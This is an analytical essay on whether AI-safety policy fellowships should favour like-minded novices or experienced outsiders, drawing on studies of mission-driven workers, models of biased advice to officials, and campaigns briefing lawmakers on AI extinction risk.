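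Gailmard and Patty considered a later stage, when an official decides whether to learn the job thoroughly. Much of what she would learn, such as an agency's record-keeping and accounting systems, has little value to other employers. They assumed that private employers pay better than the government and cited evidence from 1997 that this was true of senior managers and analysts. In their model, "slackers" care only about pay and "zealots" care about policy. Slackers never learn the job and soon leave. Zealots learn it and stay if the legislature rewards their expertise with more discretion, which they use to push policy towards their own preferences. The legislature therefore has to accept this influence to get expert officials, unless the zealots want exactly the same policies as it does.

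The same model gives a reason not to recruit too many zealots. A zealot who has learned the job will certainly stay if her influence on policy is worth more to her than the pay she gives up plus a share of the effort she spent learning the job, valued in dollars. That share equals the proportion of zealots among her possible replacements. Suppose she gives up $50,000 in pay and values the effort of learning the job at $40,000. When one in ten possible replacements is a zealot, she will certainly stay if her influence is worth more than $54,000 to her. When half of them are, the threshold rises to $70,000, because she can leave the work to someone else who cares about it. A foundation that fills Washington policy jobs with people who fear an AI catastrophe may therefore weaken each one's reason to stay.

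The lawyer does not fit either type because she cares about a different part of policy, and Gailmard and Patty's model has only one policy question. Their reasoning also applies better to an official with a secure job than to a fellow on a one-year placement. They found that zealots will put more effort into learning the job if they can expect to keep it, and a fellow has neither a permanent job nor much discretion.

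### Evidence from procurement and health work

The best evidence on officials who disagree with their bosses comes from federal purchasing. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched the personnel records of US federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data, and linked more than 15,000 procurement officers to the contracts they had overseen. Career officials keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands, so the paper could compare the contracts each officer oversaw under a president of her own party with those she oversaw under a president of the other party.

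Contracts went further over budget when the officer's party was out of power, by about 1% of their initial value, or about 6% of the average overrun. The effect was concentrated in large contracts with uncertain costs, where an officer's diligence matters most. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late when the officer's party was out of power. The effect on overruns appeared both when Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush and when Donald Trump succeeded Obama.

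Spenkuch and colleagues looked for other explanations. Officers did not get different kinds of contract when their party lost power, and the researchers found no sign that political agreement affected how their performance was rewarded. In a large survey of federal staff, employees reported more effort and a stronger sense of sharing their organisation's mission when their party held the White House. The researchers concluded that low morale was a likely cause.

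This study is good evidence that disagreeing with an employer can modestly reduce effort in a routine job. It compares officers with themselves, holding their expertise roughly constant, so it cannot show whether a like-minded novice would outperform an experienced officer who disagrees, which is the choice the foundation faces. The personnel records also leave out names in sensitive departments such as Defense, where some AI policy fellows might hope to work.

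Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues studied a choice closer to the foundation's in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), a field experiment within a nationwide drive to recruit health workers for a new post in Zambia. They compared an appeal to applicants' career prospects with an appeal to serve the community, to find out whether ambition would crowd out the wish to help. The career appeal did attract applicants who cared less about helping others, but only among the less talented. The additional talented applicants it attracted cared about others as much as the rest did, and they were the ones who got the jobs.

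Workers recruited by the career appeal also did the job better. They visited more households and organised more gatherings, according to a summary by the American Economic Association, and more children had check-ups and vaccinations. Ashraf and colleagues reported a 25% fall in child malnutrition.

These results give a programme a reason to try raising its pay and advertising its career benefits, if it can recognise talent among those who apply. They also weaken Zwetsloot's worry about paying fellows too much, but do not remove it, because a health worker in rural Zambia probably has fewer attractive job offers than an AI specialist in Washington.

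### Fit with a mission and belief in a risk

Belief in catastrophic AI risk differs from the traits in both studies. Party registration reflects a whole set of political preferences, and Ashraf and colleagues studied concern for others. The lawyer may care about other people as much as her twin does and agree with her about most of politics, but the two disagree about a forecast. If reviewers measured what the Zambian study measured, the twins could score the same.

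Motivation based on a forecast may also be less stable. If the twin becomes convinced in five years that the danger is small, she loses her reason for accepting a lower salary. A funder who wants the truth should be pleased that she can change her mind, but cannot count on her staying committed for ten years. But someone who thinks everyone's life is at stake might work far harder than an official whose party has just won an election. Neither study can show which of these effects is larger.

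The employer is different as well. In the procurement study, officers performed worse when they disagreed with the administration that employed them. A fellow works for a host office, while the foundation is closer to the donor in Besley and Ghatak's account. Suppose the twin joins a senator who considers AI catastrophe a fantasy and wants help with government contracts. The twin is then the misaligned worker, so the procurement result, if it applies here at all, favours the lawyer. The senator might still value an adviser who disagrees.

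Fellowships can avoid many such mismatches. If the twin has several offers, she can probably find an office that shares her concern, just as workers in Besley and Ghatak's model sort themselves among employers. She would then probably work hard there, but so would the lawyer in an office that cares about contracts. Good matching can therefore give a foundation much of the diligence it wants, even if some fellows do not share its views.

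Shared views probably matter more to a funder once the fellowship ends and each sister chooses her next job. The lawyer might go back to software contracts or move into health care, while the twin will look for another post dealing with AI risk. That is a good reason to prefer the twin if the funder, like Muehlhauser, expects the most important decisions to come years from now. But the twin is committed to the problem, not to working in government, so after two years she may decide she can do more about it at an AI company or an advocacy group. The lawyer may still be in the Senate when the defence bill comes up again.

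## What policy and subject expertise adds, and how easily it can be taught

Suppose the lawyer is still in the Senate when the defence bill comes up again, and her senator wants to add a half-page clause requiring the developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. To write it well, someone has to know how Congress and the agencies make rules, understand the technology, have people to call, and have a record that others can check. People call all of this expertise, but few recruits have every part of it.

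### Drafting a reporting requirement

The lawyer starts with procedure. She knows the clause has to name an agency, give it the power to write detailed rules and set a deadline, because otherwise nothing may happen for years. Companies will fear that competitors could obtain their reports under freedom of information law, so she adds an exemption. She also checks whether the clause falls under another committee's jurisdiction, because that committee's chair could keep it out of the bill.

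She is less equipped to define "the most powerful AI models". If she defines them by the computing power used to train them, a machine learning engineer would warn her that a company can make a smaller model far more capable after training, for instance by letting it work longer on each question. The engineer would also notice that her draft lets companies choose their own tests, so a company could pick an easy one and report a pass.

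Contacts save her from other mistakes. She calls a friend at the agency that will receive the reports and learns that his office has three people and no secure place to store the reports. A lawyer on the committee's staff tells her that another senator has already drafted something similar.

The senator's legislative director then has ten minutes to decide whether to trust the draft. She cannot check every line, but she can call the lawyer's former boss and ask whether the contracts held up in court. The philosophy graduate might have written an equally good clause, but the director would have no quick way to find out.

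*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring evidence on the EA Forum, has a longer list of what policy jobs require, including working with people who disagree, accepting partial wins and putting up with slow, frustrating processes. Most jobs need only some of these. A few government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy, which private reading can't replace.

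### Career managers and political appointees

Nobody has measured how much expertise improves AI policy work. The nearest comparison comes from federal management. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compares programmes run by political appointees with programmes run by career civil servants. It matches the backgrounds of bureau chiefs with the scores, from 0 to 100, that the White House budget office gave 614 of their programmes under George W. Bush. The office's examiners and the agencies together answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme. Results counted for half the score, and the rest covered purpose and design, planning, and management.

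| | Career managers | Appointees in the senior civil service | Senate-confirmed appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 37% | 25% |
| Average months as chief | 38 | 17 | 20 |
| Had managed in the private sector | 4% | 52% | 46% |
| Average programme score | 69.6 | 58.7 | 63.5 |

Appointees tended to run more expensive programmes, so Lewis adjusted for each programme's size, type and political origins. Programmes run by career managers still scored 5 to 6 points higher, about the distance from the 90th percentile to the 95th.

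Looking for the reason, he found that programmes scored 4 to 5 points higher if the chief had worked in the bureau before taking charge. Another ten months in post added 2 to 2.5 points, although the gains stopped after seven to ten years. Higher degrees, private-sector management and experience in other departments made no detectable difference to the overall score. Chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House did no better overall, but their programmes scored 13 or 14 points higher on purpose and design. That part of the score is the closest to a policy fellow's work, since it depends on stating clearly what a programme is for.

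These results favour knowing a particular office and staying there, which is narrower than general experience. The lawyer's ten years in procurement might help her a great deal in a purchasing office and hardly at all in a new AI office. The results also suggest that a chief from outside, gaining 2 to 2.5 points every ten months, would take roughly 16 to 25 months to make up for never having worked in the bureau, which is longer than a one-year fellowship. The estimate is rough, partly because a chief who does the job well may also keep it longer.

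Lewis's evidence has several weaknesses. The scores come from one administration judging its own government, and programmes dating from Democratic presidencies scored about 3.5 points lower than the rest. Lewis argued that any favouritism would have helped the president's own appointees, so the true gap could be larger. But when he replaced the scores with the budget office's summary grades, such as "effective" and "adequate", the gap was no longer statistically detectable in his full models. The estimates for bureau experience and time in post also shrank when he allowed for differences between departments. Some appointees may have wanted their programmes to fail, but the gap grew when he dropped the programmes that Republican appointees had most reason to run down, those dating from when Democrats controlled both Congress and the White House.

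Presidents appoint people for many reasons, so the study does not isolate people chosen for their commitment. A later article by Nick Gallo and Lewis comes closer to doing so. According to the abstract in The Monkey Cage's *Presidential Patronage Makes for Bad Managers* (2013), they used scores for 1,016 programmes and separated out appointees who had come from the president's campaign or party. Programmes under these appointees scored lower than those under other appointees or career managers. Gallo and Lewis added that such appointments give presidents political capital and arguably improve accountability. A foundation that picks fellows for their concern about catastrophe may likewise accept some loss of skill to get people who will pursue its purpose. The comparison is limited, though, because loyalty to a president differs from a belief about AI, and a fellow's job is to write memos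 rather than run a bureau.

### Criticism from people who share the concern

Some of the sharpest complaints about inexperience come from effective altruists and people who fear an AI catastrophe. In January 2023, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, a new chief executive took over the US arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism (EA) projects. One lesson the executive drew from that period was that EA organisations often underrate experience compared with intelligence and "value alignment", their usual phrase for mission alignment.

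A commenter who had also wanted Effective Ventures to hire more outsiders once tried to make the case with a spreadsheet of every major problem they knew of at the organisation and whether experts from outside EA had helped. The outsiders had done better than the effective altruists in some cases and worse in about as many. Another person tried the same exercise and also got mixed results. A reader then asked whether the outsiders had mostly arrived after insiders had created the problem, in which case their record would understate what they could have done from the start. The executive thought the two views were compatible, and wanted organisations to give experience somewhat more weight than they did.

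*Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* argues that working with like-minded people is efficient at first but leads to blind spots.

Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws until it ran out of money in 2025. That year he argued that the foundations judging such work had almost nobody on staff who had done it. He reviewed the public biographies of grantmakers at five large funders of AI safety, including Open Philanthropy. He counted someone as an expert in advocacy only if they had the equivalent of several years' full-time work in politics or government and some direct experience trying to persuade people to adopt a political position.

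Across five funders, he found one clear expert, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He counted a borderline case as half an expert and a person with a little experience as 15% of one, for a total equivalent to five experts. Using a similar method, he counted 19 academic-style researchers, almost four for every expert. The weights are his own, and he acknowledged that he may have missed relevant jobs, but finding only one clear expert is striking under any weighting.

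Green-Lowe thought this staffing explained why the funders supported so much more research than advocacy, since people find it easier to see the merits of work like their own. He accepted that funders consulted outsiders, but said that many of them were junior, such as first-time congressional fellows, and that grantmakers could ignore their advice without explaining why. He had a personal stake, because Open Philanthropy had declined to fund his organisation. One of his former employees blamed its closure partly on hiring too quickly, which had left it short of technical expertise. It did have plenty of the experience he wanted funders to have, because he had hired lobbyists and media specialists with at least ten years on Capitol Hill.

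Some of the funders corrected errors in Green-Lowe's draft, but he said none had answered his main point. One defender replied in the comments that the relevant teams at Open Philanthropy had only about ten people, each of whom needed many qualities. The defender added that they talked constantly with people at RAND, a large research institute, and at a Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had helped to start. Green-Lowe answered that most people at such places write research papers and have never run a campaign or lobbied a politician.

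An anonymous AI governance grantmaker, who had entered the profession young, gave a fuller defence in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Experienced people who care about AI risk are so scarce that moving one into grantmaking may lose more than it gains. That leaves funders choosing between an inexperienced person who shares their values and an experienced outsider, who does not always work out. Because shared values and initiative do not depend on experience, the grantmaker thought it was usually better to hire someone young and give them time to learn. The grantmaker also doubted that people learn much from doing advocacy, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked and often disagree about it.

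The last argument is right about one sort of knowledge, since nobody learns from lobbying for a licensing law whether it would make a catastrophe less likely. But a lobbyist does learn, often within weeks, that a committee chair will never hold a hearing on it. A funder needs to know things like that to judge whether an advocacy group can deliver what it promises. Green-Lowe also believed that feedback would come too late, but he drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if events will not correct grantmakers in time, they need colleagues with political experience to do so.

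Open Philanthropy had already hired a governance expert in April 2025, before Green-Lowe published his criticism. He acknowledged this but thought that one or two experts were too few to judge a whole field's proposals. Open Philanthropy's *(Senior) Policy Advisor* advertisement, for a role advising its AI grantmakers on policy, appeared on Daybook, one of the mainstream policy job boards he recommended.

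### What employers want and what programmes produce

Open Philanthropy's own staff had asked for experienced people before this dispute. Hazell (2023), in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We’d Like to See*, described twelve kinds of people he hoped would apply for the foundation's career grants, based partly on conversations with AI governance experts. Eleven already had a profession. They included a chip engineer, an information security specialist, a lawyer, an expert on treaties, and a Washington policy professional with a record of changing policy. Only the twelfth, a strong writer suited to journalism, might have been a beginner. Hazell wanted the chip engineer to have "recently become interested" in reducing AI risk, so he was looking for experts whose concern was new. His list does not show who received the grants.

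There is much less information from employers. For *Some talent needs in AI governance*, Clarke (2023) interviewed a small number of people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. They mainly wanted researchers who could develop a useful agenda of their own, including on policy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes this as the most comprehensive public account, but warns that it might be out of date. That paper was written by someone who had been around the field for only four months and relied on more experienced readers to check her work, but her search of three years of material found "close to zero" current public information on what policy organisations need. Unpublished data pointed to a demand for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

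Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025) covers all kinds of AI jobs in Britain. In that survey, 35% of organisations had trouble filling AI posts, and the main barriers were candidates' lack of work experience (31%) and of technical skills (30%). Very few of those jobs are likely to resemble working for a senator.

Training programmes mostly produce researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, compared with some hundreds finishing the 15 to 20 fellowships in governance and policy. A few of the policy programmes did not fill all their places, perhaps because too few applicants met their standard. Green-Lowe's former employee knew of no fellowship that trained people specifically for advocacy on AI safety. Managers are scarce too. The review's author had the impression, based on anecdotal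 evidence, that organisations looking for senior operations staff mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", a description that could also fit the philosophy graduate and the lawyer.

### Teaching the trade or persuading the expert

A foundation in that market can teach the graduate how policy works or try to convince the lawyer that the danger is serious. The choice between the two candidates depends heavily on which is easier, and the evidence on both is poor.

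In *Doing Big Things in Policy*, Schneider interviewed Kumar Garg, a former White House policy official who now advises science donors. Garg said that somebody who becomes obsessed with a technical subject can fairly soon get specialists to take them seriously, but that learning how to get a provision into the annual defence bill takes longer. If he is right, the lawyer could learn about AI models faster than the graduate could learn Congress. Lewis's figures on time in post also suggest that a newcomer needs a year or two, at least in management.

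Congressional offices seem to find newcomers useful sooner than that. Demand for TechCongress fellows suggests that offices have competed for technologists with little experience of Congress. But those fellows brought technical knowledge the offices lacked, and a graduate who has only read about AI risk brings less.

Course results do not settle how easily policy expertise can be taught. MATS, a research training programme, reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety. An analysis of several technical and governance programmes produced a similar figure, which its author had reasons to distrust. Like Horizon's retention figure, these numbers count people with jobs rather than measuring their skill. A programme could test how fast people learn policy work by having graders mark anonymised memos by graduates and by experienced staff after six months and again after two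 years. None of these accounts includes such a comparison.

Evidence on persuasion is weaker still. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, describes a campaigner who approached politicians without an existing network and reported that a third of them came to take extinction risk seriously. The result surprised his colleagues, and if the figure is accurate, persuasion is easier than most people concerned about AI risk expected. But the campaigner was judging his own success, and politicians have reason to be agreeable in meetings. Someone who takes a risk seriously also won't necessarily work on it for a decade. The Center for AI Policy held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and got three offices to accept changes to draft bills, which shows influence on wording but not on beliefs.

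Some experts have publicly changed their minds about catastrophic AI risk, while others have considered the same questions and kept their views. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, while LeCun continued to dismiss the idea. All three knew the technology extremely well, so technical knowledge alone did not determine their views. The relatively sceptical winners of Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest had also studied the case closely. A procurement lawyer who has never considered the question is a different case, and might be easier to persuade than someone with a published position to defend.

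As a rough calculation with invented costs, suppose the graduate needs two years on a junior fellow's salary of $78,000 to learn the job, a total of $156,000. If a short course on AI risk costs $5,000 per expert, persuasion is cheaper when more than about one expert in thirty becomes concerned enough to move into AI policy. This comparison is too favorable to persuasion, since the graduate does some useful work while learning and the experts who sign up are probably half convinced already. Even so, one in thirty is low enough for a foundation to try the course on a few hundred engineers and lawyers and count how many change jobs.

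The foundation would find it harder to check whether persuasion had worked than whether teaching had. A legislative director can see whether the graduate has learned to draft a clause, but nobody can see whether the lawyer now fears a catastrophe, and she has a reason to say she does if a well-paid fellowship depends on it. However, a graduate who learns procedure and makes contacts during a placement will still lack the lawyer's ten-year record. A funder who expects the crucial decisions within three years would have to recruit people who already have such a record.

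For the reporting clause, the lawyer may not need to share the foundation's views on catastrophic risk. She has to understand which dangers the tests should cover, but she can learn that while thinking them unlikely, just as people write fire codes for buildings that will almost certainly never burn. Her beliefs matter more if the senator never asks for a clause and someone in the office has to suggest one.

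## How officials weigh advice from people with known views

Suppose the twin takes the Senate job and suggests a clause requiring AI companies to test their models before release. The senator knows she thinks AI might kill everyone, and he has to decide how much to discount her advice. Economists and political scientists have worked out how well an official can do in this position, and their answers depend on why the adviser leans the way she does.

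### How much a slanted adviser can convey

Much of this work starts from the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its standard example, the right decision is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For the senator, 0 might mean no testing rules and 1 the strictest rules anyone has proposed. Only the adviser sees the number. The senator wants to match it, the adviser wants a decision higher by a fixed amount, b, and both know this. Each loses the square of the distance between the decision and the one they wanted. The adviser can say anything, and the senator cannot check it.

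The senator can't rely on exact numbers from a biased adviser. If he believed every number he heard, an adviser with a b of 0.1 would report 0.5 when she saw 0.4. Once he learned to subtract 0.1, she would add more, and the numbers would soon be meaningless.

Rough advice can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says only "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. The senator then picks the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees 0.25 wants a decision of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "low". Saying "high" would move the senator further than she wants.

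The senator can believe at most N different messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With N messages, his expected squared error is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term is the error he would make if the messages divided the scale into equal ranges. The second term is added because each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it, and he learns little from a wide range. The last column of the table gives the square root of the error, which is roughly how far off a typical decision is.

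| Adviser's slant (b) | Messages he can believe | Expected squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0065 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.29 |

An adviser with a slant of 0.25 is useless to the senator, even though the adviser knows the exact answer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that advice can take this form, but confirmed the theorem.

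In this example, the senator would do even better by letting the adviser decide. With b at 0.1, her decisions would always miss his ideal by 0.1, compared with a typical miss of 0.18 when she only advises him. Letting her decide is better whenever her slant is small enough for her advice to be informative at all. Senators leave many details to their staff, though a senator who has to defend a vote in public may want to make the decision himself.

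In the model, an adviser's slant is the distance between her views and those of the official she advises. A foundation that picks an adviser because she shares its views may therefore send a sceptical senator someone whose advice he can hardly use. She could convey a great deal to a senator who already fears a catastrophe.

### Advisers whose slant is useful

The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that an official can have good reason to consult people who lean his way, even if they are no easier to consult and he doesn't value their bias for its own sake. Their advice is useful to him when it could change his decision.

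Suppose the senator is 80% sure that a testing bill is good. He knows from experience that the twin endorses 95% of good AI bills and 60% of bad ones. A neutral expert judges 75% of bills correctly, whether they are good or bad. If the neutral expert opposes the bill, the senator's confidence drops to 57% and he still votes for it. If the twin opposes it, his confidence drops to 33% and he votes against it. Consulting the neutral expert therefore never changes his vote, while consulting the twin raises his chance of voting correctly from 80% to 84%.

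A colleague who is only 20% sure that the bill is good becomes 28% sure after the twin endorses it, so he still votes against it. He needs an adviser who dismisses talk of catastrophe, because that person's support would surprise him. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where leaders who will have to answer for a mistake can benefit when a plan's natural supporters warn against it.

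The invented figures assume that the twin sometimes declines to endorse a bill. If she endorsed every bill that restricted AI companies, her endorsement would carry no information. A senator who suspects that she backs such bills to please a funder should heavily discount her support.

Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) gives a reason to hire people on opposite sides. Suppose a researcher gets credit only when her findings move a senator away from his current plan. Each search for evidence, for or against stricter rules, succeeds 40% of the time, and evidence on both sides cancels out. Searching one side moves the senator 40% of the time and searching both moves him 48% of the time, so the second search raises her chance of credit by only 8 percentage points, and she may not bother. Now suppose he has two researchers, one for each side, and each gets credit when he moves their way.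 Each then has a 24% chance of credit from searching, three times what the second search added for the lone researcher.

Officials who rely on advocates need to hear from both sides. A senator whose only adviser on AI favors stricter rules will hear the case for them and may never see the evidence against them, unless company lobbyists supply it. Advocates may also hide evidence that hurts their side.

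*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the official but starts with a different belief about the world. Finding evidence takes effort, which the official cannot see. The adviser can withhold what she finds but cannot falsify it.

The following figures are invented but fit Che and Kartik's model. On this scale, 0 is today's testing rules, higher numbers are stricter rules, and lower numbers are looser ones. The senator's best guess is that 0 is right, and the twin's is 1. Both would give a new study as much weight as their earlier guess, so if the study pointed to 1, the senator's guess would move to 0.5. The twin expects the study to point to about 1, as she believes, so she works hard to get it done. Che and Kartik call this a persuasion motive. An adviser who shares the senator's guess but happens to like strict rules lacks this motive,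 because that adviser expects the study to point to about 0 and change nothing.

She also has a reason to find evidence she can report. The senator knows she might withhold findings that go against her view, so if she reports nothing, he takes it as a slight sign that she is hiding something and becomes less inclined to agree with her.

The drawback is that she will hide some findings. If silence left the senator at 0, she would withhold any study that pointed between −2 and 0. She would hand over a study that pointed to −3, because it would change her mind enough that she would want him to see it. The senator therefore never sees the moderately inconvenient evidence, which is probably the most common kind.

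Che and Kartik concluded that an official who can choose from many equally able advisers should pick one who disagrees with him at least a little. An adviser who disagrees slightly hides almost no evidence but works noticeably harder. They also found that letting the adviser decide can make her work less, because she no longer has anyone to persuade. The 1982 model leaves out this drawback of delegation because its adviser already knows the answer.

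### A difference of belief or a difference of goals

The twin and a sceptical senator both want to prevent a catastrophe, but disagree about how likely one is. Che and Kartik's model fits that disagreement better than the 1982 model, in which the adviser and the official would want different decisions even if both knew all the facts. The 1982 model fits an adviser who wants to please a donor, or a longtermist who would accept larger sacrifices today than the senator would.

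The two models also differ in what the official can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of advice into those in which advisers can hide information but not lie, and those in which they can say anything. An adviser may be in both positions on the same day. If the twin tells the senator that companies can pass a particular safety test by training their models on it, an engineer can check that claim, but nobody can check her claim that the chance of extinction is 10%.

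Evidence can narrow a difference in beliefs but not a difference in goals. In the invented example, after both have read the study, the twin still wants rules 0.5 stricter than the senator. If the study deserved nine times the weight of their earlier guesses, the gap would shrink to 0.1. The gap between the twin and a senator sceptical about extinction may stay wide for years, because extinction has no track record to study, and he will find her advice on it nearly as hard to use as advice from someone with different goals. Their beliefs about the design of a reporting rule should converge much faster, because results come in within months.

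A senator may also have to choose between the philosophy graduate, who agrees with him and knows little, and the lawyer, who knows more and disagrees. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, modelled a leader who can consult either or both of two such advisers. They found that a leader who starts by consulting both may do better to drop the ally as the informed adviser's bias grows, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser. Dropping the ally probably works for the same reason that the adviser stayed honest in the "low" and "high" example. The informed adviser exaggerates less when a false report would push the decision too far, and each report has less influence when the leader also listens to someone else.

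### Experiments on advocacy and disclosure

These models assume that officials correct sensibly for what they know about an adviser. Experiments on ordinary people offer some evidence on whether listeners do this.

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether scientists lose credibility when they take a position. In 2014 they asked over 1,200 American adults to read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, as a co-author explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The versions ranged from plain information to support for a specific policy. Wilson lost credibility only when he called for building nuclear power plants, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. He did not lose credibility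 when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one other specific recommendation.

The result suggests that an AI adviser would lose less trust by holding a view than by backing a contested policy. Wilson could say that climate change was dangerous and that people should do something about it without a detectable loss of trust. Similarly, the twin could probably say that AI is dangerous, but might lose trust if she called for a ban on the most advanced systems. The study could have missed small losses of trust, though, because each of its six versions had only about 200 of the 1,235 participants. The analogy is also loose, because the participants were members of the public rating a stranger, while a senator sees his adviser's work every day and may lose an election by following the advice.

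In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins seen from a distance, with advice from someone who had a better look at it. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Disclosing this made matters worse, because advisers exaggerated more once the conflict was disclosed and guessers did not discount the advice as much as they should have.

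In an invented example, a jar holds $17. An adviser with a hidden conflict of interest says $20, and the guesser trims this to $18, which is $1 too high. After disclosure, the adviser says $24, and the guesser, now more suspicious, trims this to $20, which is $3 too high.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) tested two explanations for the exaggeration. An adviser may inflate her advice because she expects the listener to discount it. She may also feel that, having given fair warning, she is free to exaggerate. Both could apply to the twin. If she opens every meeting by saying that she worries about extinction, she may feel entitled to be more alarming afterwards, and the senator may think he has corrected for her outlook when he has corrected for only part of it.

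Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argued that many of those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. That objection matters here because the twin would be sincere. Reputation may restrain her more than disclosure does. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and argued that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. People will stop asking a Senate adviser whose predictions keep failing, although a prediction of catastrophe may not be proved wrong for decades. A programme's disclosure rules for its fellows can at best be one safeguard among several.

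### Speaking plainly about extinction

Campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about how much of that fear to share with lawmakers. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), tells them directly. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. She asked each to support a statement whose opening sentence mentions "the risk of extinction from AI". The first staff and MPs to see it told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

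García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that about a third of the first 70 or so lawmakers she met supported it. She had found that if she simply said AI could cause extinction, she had to prove it herself and lacked the standing to do so. Instead, she showed lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies.

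Her method relies on the kind of surprise that Calvert described, since people seldom warn that their own product might kill everyone. But the warning is surprising only if the listener thinks it goes against the speaker's interests. Some lawmakers told her that the company heads were exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. She answered by pointing to Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, and to employees who had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares.

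By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, and the statement had over 100 supporters. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she advises campaigners to give every audience the same message, to say when a subject is outside their expertise and to be open about how certain they are. A lawmaker who learns that a campaigner gave a colleague a different argument will stop trusting both arguments.

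The number of lawmakers backing ControlAI's campaign reached 125 by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About 48.5% of lawmakers who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, a climate campaign and probably the closest parallel, gained about 45 supporters a year. The assessment's writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI and declare the conflict of interest.

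These figures show that lawmakers will sign a statement that mentions extinction, but they are weaker evidence that lawmakers believe the warning. The people who accepted a meeting were probably more open to the idea than those who did not reply. García Martínez reported that after the first 40 to 50 supporters, lawmakers began recruiting one another, so later signatures partly reflect trust in colleagues. The statement also attributes the extinction warning to scientists and company heads. Its own claim is that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and it calls for binding regulation, so a lawmaker who doubted that extinction was likely could sign it honestly.

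Advisers can instead lead with dangers that officials already deal with, such as biological weapons or competition with China. A senator can support testing whether a model helps people build a pathogen without accepting any forecast about superintelligence, and the resulting law would be useful even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. Lawmakers often start with these familiar dangers. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April 2026 congressional roundtable where one member worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data and another about AI-generated pornography, before the talk turned to whether AI might destroy humanity. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that a House hearing about China also turned to dangerous AI in general.

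Leading with narrower harms is a problem if the adviser hides her main reason. The corrections in the models all depend on the official knowing which way the adviser leans. If the twin presents herself as a specialist in biological weapons and never mentions extinction, the senator will take her advice at face value. She gains influence until he finds out, and then he has to reconsider every memo she has written. She can avoid this by leading with biology and answering truthfully when he asks what worries her most. ControlAI does something similar in the United States, where it describes its subject as the "global and national security risks from superintelligent AI".

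More US lawmakers became alarmed about AI causing human extinction in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger said Coxon was right and estimated the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Bernie Sanders invited senators of both parties to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency".

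Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Later, a meeting he had planned with one representative drew about six, according to an interview quoted by thezvi, a newsletter that shares his concern. They asked him how much time was left and what they should do.

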